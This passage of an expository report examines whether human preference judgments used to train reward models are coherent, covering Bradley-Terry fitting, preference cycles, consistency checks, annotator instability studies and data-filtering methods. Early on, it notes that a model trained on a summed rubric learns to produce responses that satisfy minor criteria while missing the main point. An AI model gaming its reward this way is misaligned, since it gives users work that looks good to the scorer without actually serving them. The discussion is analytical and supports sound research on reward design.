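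Simple sums predict these choices very well, but they can miss how a person decides. For one participant, years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The trade-off between life-years and drinking therefore depended on the number of dependents, so preferential independence failed. Logistic regression did not reveal this interaction, yet its accuracy for this participant was 76%, close to the flexible model's 78%. The difference is well within the variation between repeated runs, and it would be unwise to conclude much from one person. Still, the example suggests that predictive accuracy is a weak test of whether attribute scores may be added, because an interaction affects accuracy only on the pairs where it changes the choice.

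The distinction matters more for a reward than for a prediction. A sum can predict most choices between ordinary responses and still be badly wrong about responses that cover every minor point but miss the main one. Annotators rarely see such responses, but a model trained on the sum learns to produce them. Benchmarks can also hide the problem. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines the correct order by a count of criteria met, so its results measure how accurately a method adds, but not whether adding is right.

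No reward-learning team appears to have published a study in which it asked its annotators any of the four independence questions before summing their ratings. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues assumed independent judgments, and the rubric researchers inferred dependence from what went wrong in training or from the logic of the criteria. Yet a basic test would take little effort. A team could take an accurate answer and an inaccurate one, write a clear and a muddled version of each, and ask annotators whether going from muddled to clear improves the accurate answer more than the inaccurate one. If most of them say it does, the team has no grounds for adding their accuracy and clarity ratings as they stand.

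## What a consistency check can reveal

A consistency check is a question whose answer should follow from earlier answers. Keeney used one to test Nair's curve for retained earnings. A team can run such checks without knowing which response is better. A failed check shows that some answers conflict, but not which answer is wrong.

### What counts as incoherent

A set of answers is incoherent if no score of the assumed form could produce it. For example, if people always choose the response with the higher score, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A is incoherent, because A would have to score higher than itself. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that a score can represent someone's ranking only if the ranking is transitive, meaning that it never runs in a circle like this.

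The Bradley-Terry model gives every choice some probability, so only the frequencies of choices can contradict it. A single cycle, in which someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, doesn't contradict it, and neither does picking A today and B tomorrow. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Each has odds of 7 to 3, and under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or about 84.5% of the time. If A beats C only 40% of the time, no set of scores fits all three frequencies.

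*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general rule that Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop, such as from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Here the log odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.41, which add up to 2.1. With ten answers per pair, that total is only about 1.8 standard errors from zero and could be luck, but with a hundred answers per pair, it is 5.7 standard errors from zero and luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

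Fitting a reward model to these choices produces no warning. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit settles on the closest probabilities that Bradley-Terry allows, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. If people compared all three pairs equally often, the fitted model predicts that A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 53% and A beats C 57%, so two fairly clear preferences end up close to even.

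Random errors, changes of mind and disagreement between people can also look like incoherence. If an annotator made a random error, most of their answers will go the other way when they answer the same question several more times. A change of mind lasts, as when Nair lowered the ideal for formal training, so the later answer should replace the earlier one. Disagreement between people appears only after a team pools their answers, and it can occur even when each person is coherent.

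### Repeated, swapped and reworded questions

| Check | What changes | Failure rate for random answers | What can pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated item | Only the time | 50% | Remembered answers; a habit of picking the first response |
| Swapped order | Which response comes first | 50% | A steady bias, such as towards length |
| Reworded item | The wording, but not the content | 50% | A steady bias that the rewording doesn't touch |
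| Three options | The pairing | 25% | Errors that happen to leave a possible order |
| Two formats | How the annotator answers | About 50% | A bias that both formats share |

The first two checks work best together. An annotator who always picks the response on the left will pass every exact repeat and fail every repeat with the order swapped. An annotator who answers at random will fail half of each.

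The order in which options are presented also affects AI judges. Wasson and colleagues asked five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. They used six sets of scenarios per model and presented every pair in both orders. In 26 of the 30 cases, reversing the order changed the model's ranking of moral principles or the way its answers failed to form one. In one case, the principle that xAI's Grok had ranked most serious fell to second from last. The models did not reason step by step before answering, and doing so might have made their answers more consistent.

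Different replies to a reworded question are harder to interpret, because the new wording can change the question's meaning. An annotator who answers "Which answer is more helpful?" and "Which answer would you rather receive?" differently may be sensibly distinguishing between a stranger's needs and their own. A safer check keeps the question the same and changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two sentences in the instructions.

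None of these checks can detect a steady bias. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. An annotator who always chooses the longer response will pass every test in the table, and so will one who gives insincere answers according to a fixed plan.

### Cycles among three options

Comparing three options in pairs can produce eight patterns of answers. Six correspond to rankings of the options, and the other two are cycles. Someone who answers at random therefore looks coherent three quarters of the time. The chance that random answers contain no cycles falls below 5% only after eleven sets of three comparisons. If the annotator is allowed one cycle, it takes about twenty sets.

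A single cycle doesn't prove carelessness either. If Bradley-Terry holds exactly and an annotator prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and A to C 84.5% of the time, the annotator will still produce a cycle about 15% of the time. Those cycles should split evenly between the two directions, because the chance of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155, or 0.076, and the chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845, also 0.076. A clear surplus in one direction is therefore evidence against the model, however noisy the annotator is.

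Such a surplus can come from a simple rule. Suppose an annotator picks the shorter response unless the other is at least three percentage points more accurate. Response A is 96% accurate and has 300 words, B is 94% accurate and has 200, and C is 92% accurate and has 100. The annotator picks B over A and C over B because they are shorter, but picks A over C because it is four points more accurate. Repeating the questions would give the same answers, so only the three-way check can expose the cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains cycles in general as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) adds that vague instructions encourage this. Someone asked for the "better" sentence may judge one pair on grammar and the next on meaning, and transitivity is a fair test of an annotator only if the criteria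 stay the same.

It isn't clear how often people's preferences form cycles. Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) produced cycles with gambles designed to provoke them, and papers on reward models still cite it. But Wasson and colleagues cite several later studies that found that human choices were transitive once the analysis allowed properly for randomness. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists, so it treats transitivity as a sign of a more capable judge.

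### Checking ratios in the analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process, which Yang, Pan and colleagues used to set rubric weights, has a built-in consistency check. For every pair of attributes, the respondent judges how many times more important one is than the other. With three attributes, two of these ratios are enough to fix the weights, so the third can be used to check whether the judgments are consistent.

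Suppose someone says that accuracy is twice as important as clarity and that clarity is twice as important as brevity. Accuracy should then be four times as important as brevity, but the person says that they are equally important. The method summarises a table of ratios with a number called its principal eigenvalue, which for three attributes is

λ = 1 + t + 1/t, where t is the cube root of (2 × 2) / 1

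The fraction divides the implied ratio by the stated one. If the two ratios agree, t is 1 and λ is 3. Here t is 1.587 and λ is 3.217. The consistency index is (λ − 3) / 2, or 0.109. Dividing it by 0.58, the average index for random answers about three attributes, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.19. This is above the usual limit of 0.1, which is a tenth of the average inconsistency of random answers, so the analyst should ask again.

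Without the check, the method would have produced weights of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26 without warning. The first two answers alone imply 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, so the third answer removes most of accuracy's lead.

The 0.1 limit is loose. If the person had said that accuracy was twice as important as brevity, which is half the ratio implied by their other answers, the consistency ratio would have been only 0.05. The check also doesn't show whether the person had any range in mind. Someone who gives ratios of 2, 2 and 4 for "importance" without thinking about how much each attribute varies gets a perfect score.

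### When two formats disagree

Asking about the same trade-off in two formats is the most demanding check, because the person can't pass by repeating a remembered answer. Morton's house buyer gave matching answers to the swing and trade-off questions, and so passed.

People often fail consistency checks in a predictable direction. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose between the bets and later priced each one separately. Many chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they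 had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer.

Random error can't easily explain such a lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that the two tasks lead people to think differently. People focus on the odds when they choose, but when they set a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough. No single score can fit both sets of answers, because the score for the safe bet would have to be both higher and lower than the score for the long shot.

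Reward-learning teams often mix formats in a similar way. The best HelpSteer2 model, for example, learned from both ratings and choices. If a rating scale draws attention to one quality, such as completeness, and a side-by-side comparison to another, such as tone, a model trained on both kinds of data learns a blend that matches neither judgment. The gambling result involved prices and bets rather than ratings and responses, so it only suggests where to look. A team could count how often annotators choose the response they rated lower, and check whether those responses have something in common. If they are mostly the shorter ones, for example, length probably counts more in one format than in the other. Reversals with no pattern would look more like noise, and averaging the two formats would then do little harm.

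### Coherent people with a cyclic majority

Incoherence in pooled data need not come from any individual. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as follows.

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each of the three annotators has coherent preferences. Yet annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A different two thirds of the group supports each of these preferences, which together form what voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

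The percentages that are inconsistent with Bradley-Terry can arise in the same way. If four annotators in ten have the first ranking, three have the second and three have the third, then A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 40%. Ten people who all waver at those rates would produce the same totals. To tell the two groups apart, a team must have each person compare all three pairs. Annotators with coherent rankings would never give cyclic answers, while those who waver would do so about a third of the time if each answer were independent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* makes the related point that a team can't identify types of annotator from separate two-way choices and needs rankings of three or more responses. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) describes a model in which one human or AI chooser draws at random from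 several coherent rankings, so the same totals could also come from a single person whose priorities shift from day to day.

How often majorities are cyclic depends on how opinions are distributed. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. Under the paper's model of preferences, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Real annotators share many opinions, which makes cycles rarer than in a random mixture.

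Pooling can also hide incoherence. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's choices over all the scenarios and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have clear, nearly identical moral rankings. But for three of those four, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets of scenarios. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which pooling choices from several coherent orderings produces cycles.

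### What Bradley-Terry fitting does with disagreement

When annotators disagree, fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote, and the formula used to fit it is the voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that when every response can have any score, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and others dislike.

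Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, because they have to score new responses from features they share with old ones. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies how this restriction affects two basic requirements. Pareto optimality means that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response must get the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency means that if the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it must do so. The paper proves that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both requirements, even if every annotator has compared every pair.

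A version of their counterexample shows how every annotator can be overruled. Suppose responses differ in detail and warmth. Two thirds of annotators like both and value a point of warmth three times as much as a point of detail. The other third dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Majority's score | Minority's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
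| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks them A, B, C and the minority ranks them C, B, A, so two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. Bradley-Terry fits these votes best with evenly spaced scores. Detail is already evenly spaced, at 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the fit puts all its weight on detail and none on warmth.

We can extend the example by adding a near-copy of each response. Each copy has 0.1 less detail than its original, and C's copy also has 0.05 more warmth. Every annotator prefers C's copy to C, the majority for its warmth and the minority for its brevity. Fitting all six responses gives weights of about 0.42 for detail and 0.09 for warmth, so C scores 0 and its copy scores about −0.04. The model therefore ranks C above its copy, contrary to the unanimous preference. This also violates pairwise majority consistency, because some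 choice of weights would have reproduced the majority's own ranking, but the fit produced a different one.

The fitted weights misrank the unanimous pair because its two responses are so similar. This error barely worsens the fit, while changing the weights to correct it would worsen the fit on many comparisons between very different responses. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe this as a limited budget that the most common and most distant comparisons use up. They proved that unanimity can still fail with more flexible scores, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Choosing the comparisons carefully helps more. If the differences between compared responses are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions, a weighted sum respects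 unanimity under some further assumptions, though it can still overrule majorities.

These theorems show what can happen but not how often. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and large reward models usually learn their features instead of keeping them fixed. They also designed a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, and for each place it looks at the responses the features allow there and chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. The rule never contradicts a unanimous preference.

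Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how much a weighted sum must change to satisfy the requirements. When majority preferences form a cycle, their method drops enough of them to break it but keeps all the unanimous ones. On a real dataset that recorded who gave each answer, the resulting weighted sum violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than one produced by ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting.

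### Why most datasets can't show a cycle

A cycle of preferences needs at least three responses to the same prompt. Many datasets have only two, and then any percentage of annotators preferring one response fits Bradley-Terry, because the gap between the two scores can be as large or small as necessary. Pukdee and colleagues' condition for a perfect fit covers only the pairs that people compared, so a dataset with one pair per prompt always meets it. In that case, meeting the condition results from how the team collected the data and isn't evidence that the annotators were coherent.

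A dataset can be large and still not allow a consistency check. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human choices between two answers, covering 300,000 questions. Even when a question has three answers, testing for a cycle requires judgments on all three pairs, and a cycle shows that an individual is inconsistent only if the same person judged all three. Rankings like the ones Ouyang and colleagues collected don't help either, because the comparisons derived from a ranking can't form a cycle.

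A small set of checks would take little extra time. Suppose 40 annotators make 30,000 comparisons at seven minutes each, which takes 3,500 hours. Showing each annotator 20 of their earlier pairs again, some days later and in swapped order, adds 800 comparisons, or about 93 hours, which is less than 3% extra. Someone answering at random would match their earlier choices on 15 or more of the 20 pairs only 2% of the time, while someone who is 85% consistent would do so 93% of the time. The team could therefore assess the consistency of individual annotators as well as the whole group.

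Testing for a cycle takes more work than repeating a comparison. Adding a third response to each of 300 existing pairs and asking the original annotator for the two missing comparisons would require 600 more comparisons, or 70 hours. If the true cycle rate were about 10%, the estimate would have a standard error of about two percentage points. Each annotator would have fewer than eight tests, too few to judge anyone individually. Repeats are therefore better for finding careless annotators, and three-way checks are best reserved for finding out whether a single score suits the task.

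### Mistakes and reasonable cycles

Decision analysts mostly treat incoherence as a mistake that the person can correct on reflection. The classic argument for correcting it is the money pump. Someone who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and will end up with the option they started with and less money. The annotator with the three-point accuracy rule might well drop that rule after seeing all three responses together.

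Some apparent incoherence is reasonable. An annotator may find a funny poem and a sad one impossible to compare, yet still see that fixing a clumsy line improves the funny one. Forced to choose, they might pick the improved funny poem over the original 95% of the time, and pick either version over the sad poem 50% of the time. Bradley-Terry can't fit these choices, because if the original ties with the sad poem, the improved version should also beat the sad poem 95% of the time. The annotator has made no mistake and would give the same answers on reflection. Letting annotators answer "I can't compare these" would record the judgment accurately, and Bianconi's method uses those answers to look for hidden attributes.

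Context can also give people good reasons to judge differently. An annotator may learn from a third response that the first two left out a drug interaction, and then compare those two differently. Their earlier comparison is out of date because they made it without knowing about the interaction.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a preference model that can represent cycles. The model gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest case, two numbers place each response on a circle. Whether one response beats another depends on the angle between them, so three responses a third of a turn apart can each beat the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. With no further scaling, each would beat the next about 70% of the time.

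On test sets made of cycles, this model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50% and 63%. The researchers had constructed the cycles by switching criteria between comparisons, such as judging one pair on honesty and another on helpfulness. The experiment shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them. The model also raised the average score on RewardBench from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. These gains probably have little to do with cycles, because an ordinary score can represent any set of answers to RewardBench's two-way choices.

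*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a weakness in this design: for any fixed length of list, some cycles are so complicated that the model can't also represent a response that beats every member of the cycle. The paper's own model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part. The same kind of split works on the example with 70%, 70% and 40%. The log-odds around the loop add up to 2.1, so each step has a cyclic part of 0.70. This leaves a ranking in which A leads B and B leads C by 0.15 each. Most of the pattern is cyclic, and an ordinary reward model would keep only the ranking. On RewardBench 2, a newer test, the combined model improved on earlier models by about one percentage point with a small base model. The cycles in the paper's dedicated tests were again artificial.

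Even when a preference model can represent a cycle, it doesn't settle what to train towards, because no single response is best. Halpern and colleagues describe a solution from voting theory, the maximal lottery, which gives each response a probability such that no other mixture beats it on average. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea by training a language model so that no other model's responses are preferred to its own on average. In the example, the lottery would choose A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, although Bradley-Terry ranks B above C.

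Choosing at random among the three responses is a defensible compromise if ten people want different things from a poem. It is harder to defend for medical advice, because patients with the same question would get different answers. If the cycle came from one hurried annotator, choosing at random would preserve an inconsistency that the annotator might have resolved after seeing the three responses side by side.

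## How unstable human feedback is, and whether filtering it helps

Few preference datasets include the same person's answers to a repeated question, so the evidence on annotator stability comes from a few studies. In the most careful ones, people reversed roughly a tenth to a fifth of their answers on close calls and almost none on easy ones. It is less clear that removing unstable answers improves the trained model, because filtering experiments have mostly tested whether annotators agree with someone else, not with themselves.

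### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for annotators who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical prompts. They kept pairs of prompts that the same annotator had rated, if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts between an annotator's scores.

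By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. But neither figure measures only how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the search matched the prompts, not the responses that people were scoring. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, so in the others the annotator may have liked one response better. The rate also depends on which pairs the researchers include. In an appendix, the same two thresholds classify 54.9% of a pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs as inconsistent.

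The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. The 35.7% includes cases where an annotator reasonably scored the more harmful prompt 20 points higher. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, these make up about 106 of the 240 cases, and leaving them out would lower the rate to about 20%.

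The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. An annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One pair is about how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while overriding its safety systems, and one annotator scored the two wordings 100 and 0. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 24.2% of ratings for the reactor pair, but in only 5.0% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

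### Four kinds of answer

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers with little relation to their earlier ones. He argued that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway, which researchers call a non-attitude. Psychologists, including Paul Slovic, later described constructed preferences, which people form while answering, based on whatever the question draws their attention to. Ghafouri and colleagues add two more categories: measurement artifacts, which come from confusion or inattention, and genuine preferences, which may still be unsettled.

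They applied these categories to 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator scored identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart.

| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
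| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

All 44 cases were chosen because the scores differed, so they can't show how often people score an exact repeat differently. The classification also rests on the researchers' judgment, since they called an answer a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any reason to have a preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like went into that category, and no case involving opinions, values or creative tasks did. This pattern mostly follows from how Ghafouri and colleagues defined the categories, though they take it as evidence that the categories are meaningful. The annotator who scored the greeting might have had a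 steady view of it but used the scale inconsistently, giving 50 for "fine" on one day and 100 for "nothing wrong with it" on another.

The paper argues that non-attitudes matter most for judgments about values, but most of the 44 it found in PRISM were about small talk, and only 4 had value-laden content. This is fairly good news for a team cleaning its data, because it can remove greetings without losing anyone's judgments about values.

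Repeating a question cannot reveal that annotators understand it differently. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, and a reward model trained on their pooled answers will learn a mixture of the two qualities. To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators or looking for questions that divide groups who otherwise answer alike. The team can fix the problem by specifying which meaning it wants or asking about each separately, but not by dropping either annotator.

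### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering would change which prompts count as harmful. They split the PluriHarms annotators at the median of an inconsistency measure, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much, although the abstract describes the full 13.2 points as the shift that filtering produces.

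A bigger problem is that the measure doesn't use repeated questions. For each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, it divides the variance of an annotator's scores by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who gives every privacy prompt about 20 and every child-safety prompt about 90 gets a low ratio. Someone who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a request for help with stalking 90 gets a higher ratio, even if they would repeat both scores next week. This could also explain the link with leniency, since a strict annotator may score nearly everything in a dangerous theme highly, while a lenient one saves high scores for the worst requests.

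Differences between themes account for about half of the variance in the ratios, and differences between annotators account for only about 11%. This fits the explanation that the ratio mostly reflects how varied the prompts in each theme are. Annotators' age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost nothing.

The other headline result is that, in simulated panels of five annotators, filtering flips the majority label (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix lists 17 prompts whose label changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half, but it doesn't show how these counts produce 18.6%. Some close votes would also flip if the annotators were split at random, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, and they say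 it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by their measures would improve one.

### The same choice on ten days

Studies designed to repeat questions give more reliable numbers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeatedly showed six of the pairs, changing the order of the patients and their features. In the larger of their two studies (52 people analysed), participants departed from their own usual choice less than 1% of the time on average in uncontroversial cases, but 12 to 14% of the time in the three controversial ones. Only five people never changed an answer.

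Haste doesn't seem to have caused the reversals. In the controversial cases, people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10. They also had to confirm every choice, and went back to change one less than 2% of the time, so few of the reversals can have been misclicks. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the reversals either, since one uncontroversial pair differed in five ways, as did all three controversial pairs. The best predictor was how strongly the person favoured one patient over the other, with weaker preferences reversed more often. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this strength from all of each person's choices, including those in the repeated cases.

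The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people reverse their choices more often when the options are closer in value. Under this model, someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time acts as though the two patients' scores were about 1.8 apart. The reversals are useful data because they show that the choice was fairly close. Deleting the minority answers would make the preference look unanimous and the fitted gap too large. A filter that ignored difficulty would also penalise annotators who happened to get the hardest pairs.

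*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when their choices in the non-repeated cases implied a close call. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the person's priorities had shifted. When neural networks were trained on individuals' choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and fitted models were both stable. For a single language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. Someone who reverses their answers is harder to predict however good the model is, so these gaps don't show that dropping the unstable participants would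 make the model better for everyone else.

The two groups with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have been getting tired, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide to what they think, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are. The choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

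Questioning people can help them form their preferences, as with Nair's 2.25 degrees. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about the same kind of kidney decision. When asked for their reasons, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. Another came to see the hours a patient could work as a sign of their quality of life after the transplant. A screening rule would have recorded all three as inconsistent.

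### Does cleaning the data produce better models?

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 automatic methods for cleaning preference data on four datasets. Some methods use GPT-4o or a set of reward models to look for choices that seem wrong. Others apply rules about the quality of the prompt or response. Eight methods remove the suspect pairs, and five flip them so that the losing response becomes the winner. Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset using direct preference optimisation and scored the results with a reward model not used in the cleaning.

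| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that most of six reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only pairs that all six dispute | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
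| Flip those pairs | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing the pairs that the majority vote marked as unreliable gave the highest score on every dataset. Flipping labels gave worse results than no cleaning in 17 of 20 cases. Removal was safer, but 13 of its 32 results were also worse than no cleaning. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked as unreliable, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither response to such a prompt is worth learning from, so flipping the label doesn't help. Ghafouri and colleagues found most of their non-attitudes in similar material.

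On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models dispute scored 3.27, while removing those that most of them dispute scored 8.48 and no cleaning scored 6.32. This is hard to explain, because the unanimous rule removes only the clearest of the cases that the majority rule removes. Scores that vary this much may depend partly on chance in a training run, which would make the smaller differences in the table hard to trust.

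The majority vote also worked well with other training algorithms, improving the score in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. In one of the two exceptions, the score on HelpSteer2 fell sharply, from 6.92 to 4.31. Across five base models, the majority vote always helped on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF but only half the time on the other two datasets. The benchmark also reports how often GPT-4o judged the cleaned model's responses to be at least as good as the original's. This figure counts ties as successes, so it would be above 50% even if the two models were equally good.

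None of the 13 methods tests whether a person's choices are coherent. The majority vote removes a choice that conflicts with most reward models' rankings, even if the annotator would make the same choice every time, and it keeps a random choice that happens to match those rankings. Because another reward model then scores the result, some of the improvement may come from training on data that fits preferences reward models share. Yeh and Li point out that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so they couldn't measure how many correct labels each method removed.

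### Weighting annotators by agreement

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to judging the annotators themselves. Its method assumes that each comparison has a true answer, which may be a tie. It estimates these answers from everyone's votes, then estimates how often each annotator gives them. It then re-estimates the answers, counting reliable annotators' votes more, and repeats the process until the estimates settle. It drops the comparisons it infers to be ties and weights the rest by how strongly reliable annotators agree. With five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51, so a contested comparison still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

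They tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, again using Llama-3-8B and direct preference optimisation.

| Treatment | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Removing the comparisons annotators felt least sure about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Reliability estimates without the weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
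| Reliability estimates and weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from re-estimating the answers. This step classed 29% of comparisons as ties, against 12% under an ordinary majority vote, so some of the benefit may come from leaving out close calls. Harsher weights, which fall to zero when reliable annotators are evenly split, cancelled the gain and brought the AlpacaEval result back to 35.5%. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, the full method lowered the Arena-Hard result from 78.2% to 77.1%.

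Reliability here means agreement with other annotators, so someone who consistently holds an unusual view gets a low score. Huang and colleagues also found that the annotators with the very lowest scores had mostly labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so a team that removed them would often be excluding people because of a small sample. Their second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated each position in the list of ratings as one person.

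No published experiment appears to have repeated questions to annotators, removed those who contradicted themselves and trained a reward model on the remaining data. Such an experiment would need a control that removes the same number of annotators at random, because any removal shrinks the dataset. It should also test the model on new choices by the removed annotators. Otherwise the filter could seem to work just because the remaining annotators are easier to predict.

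### Whose answers are left

The main objection to filtering is that it changes whose values the model learns. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that whether removing annotators is legitimate depends on their role. If they are extending the developers' own judgments to new cases, the developers may drop anyone who diverges too far. Ouyang and colleagues took this view, and used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators. If annotators provide evidence about facts, a team should look for people who know the subject. But if they represent the public, removing people for disagreeing defeats the purpose. In an early project, Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few for very poor work.

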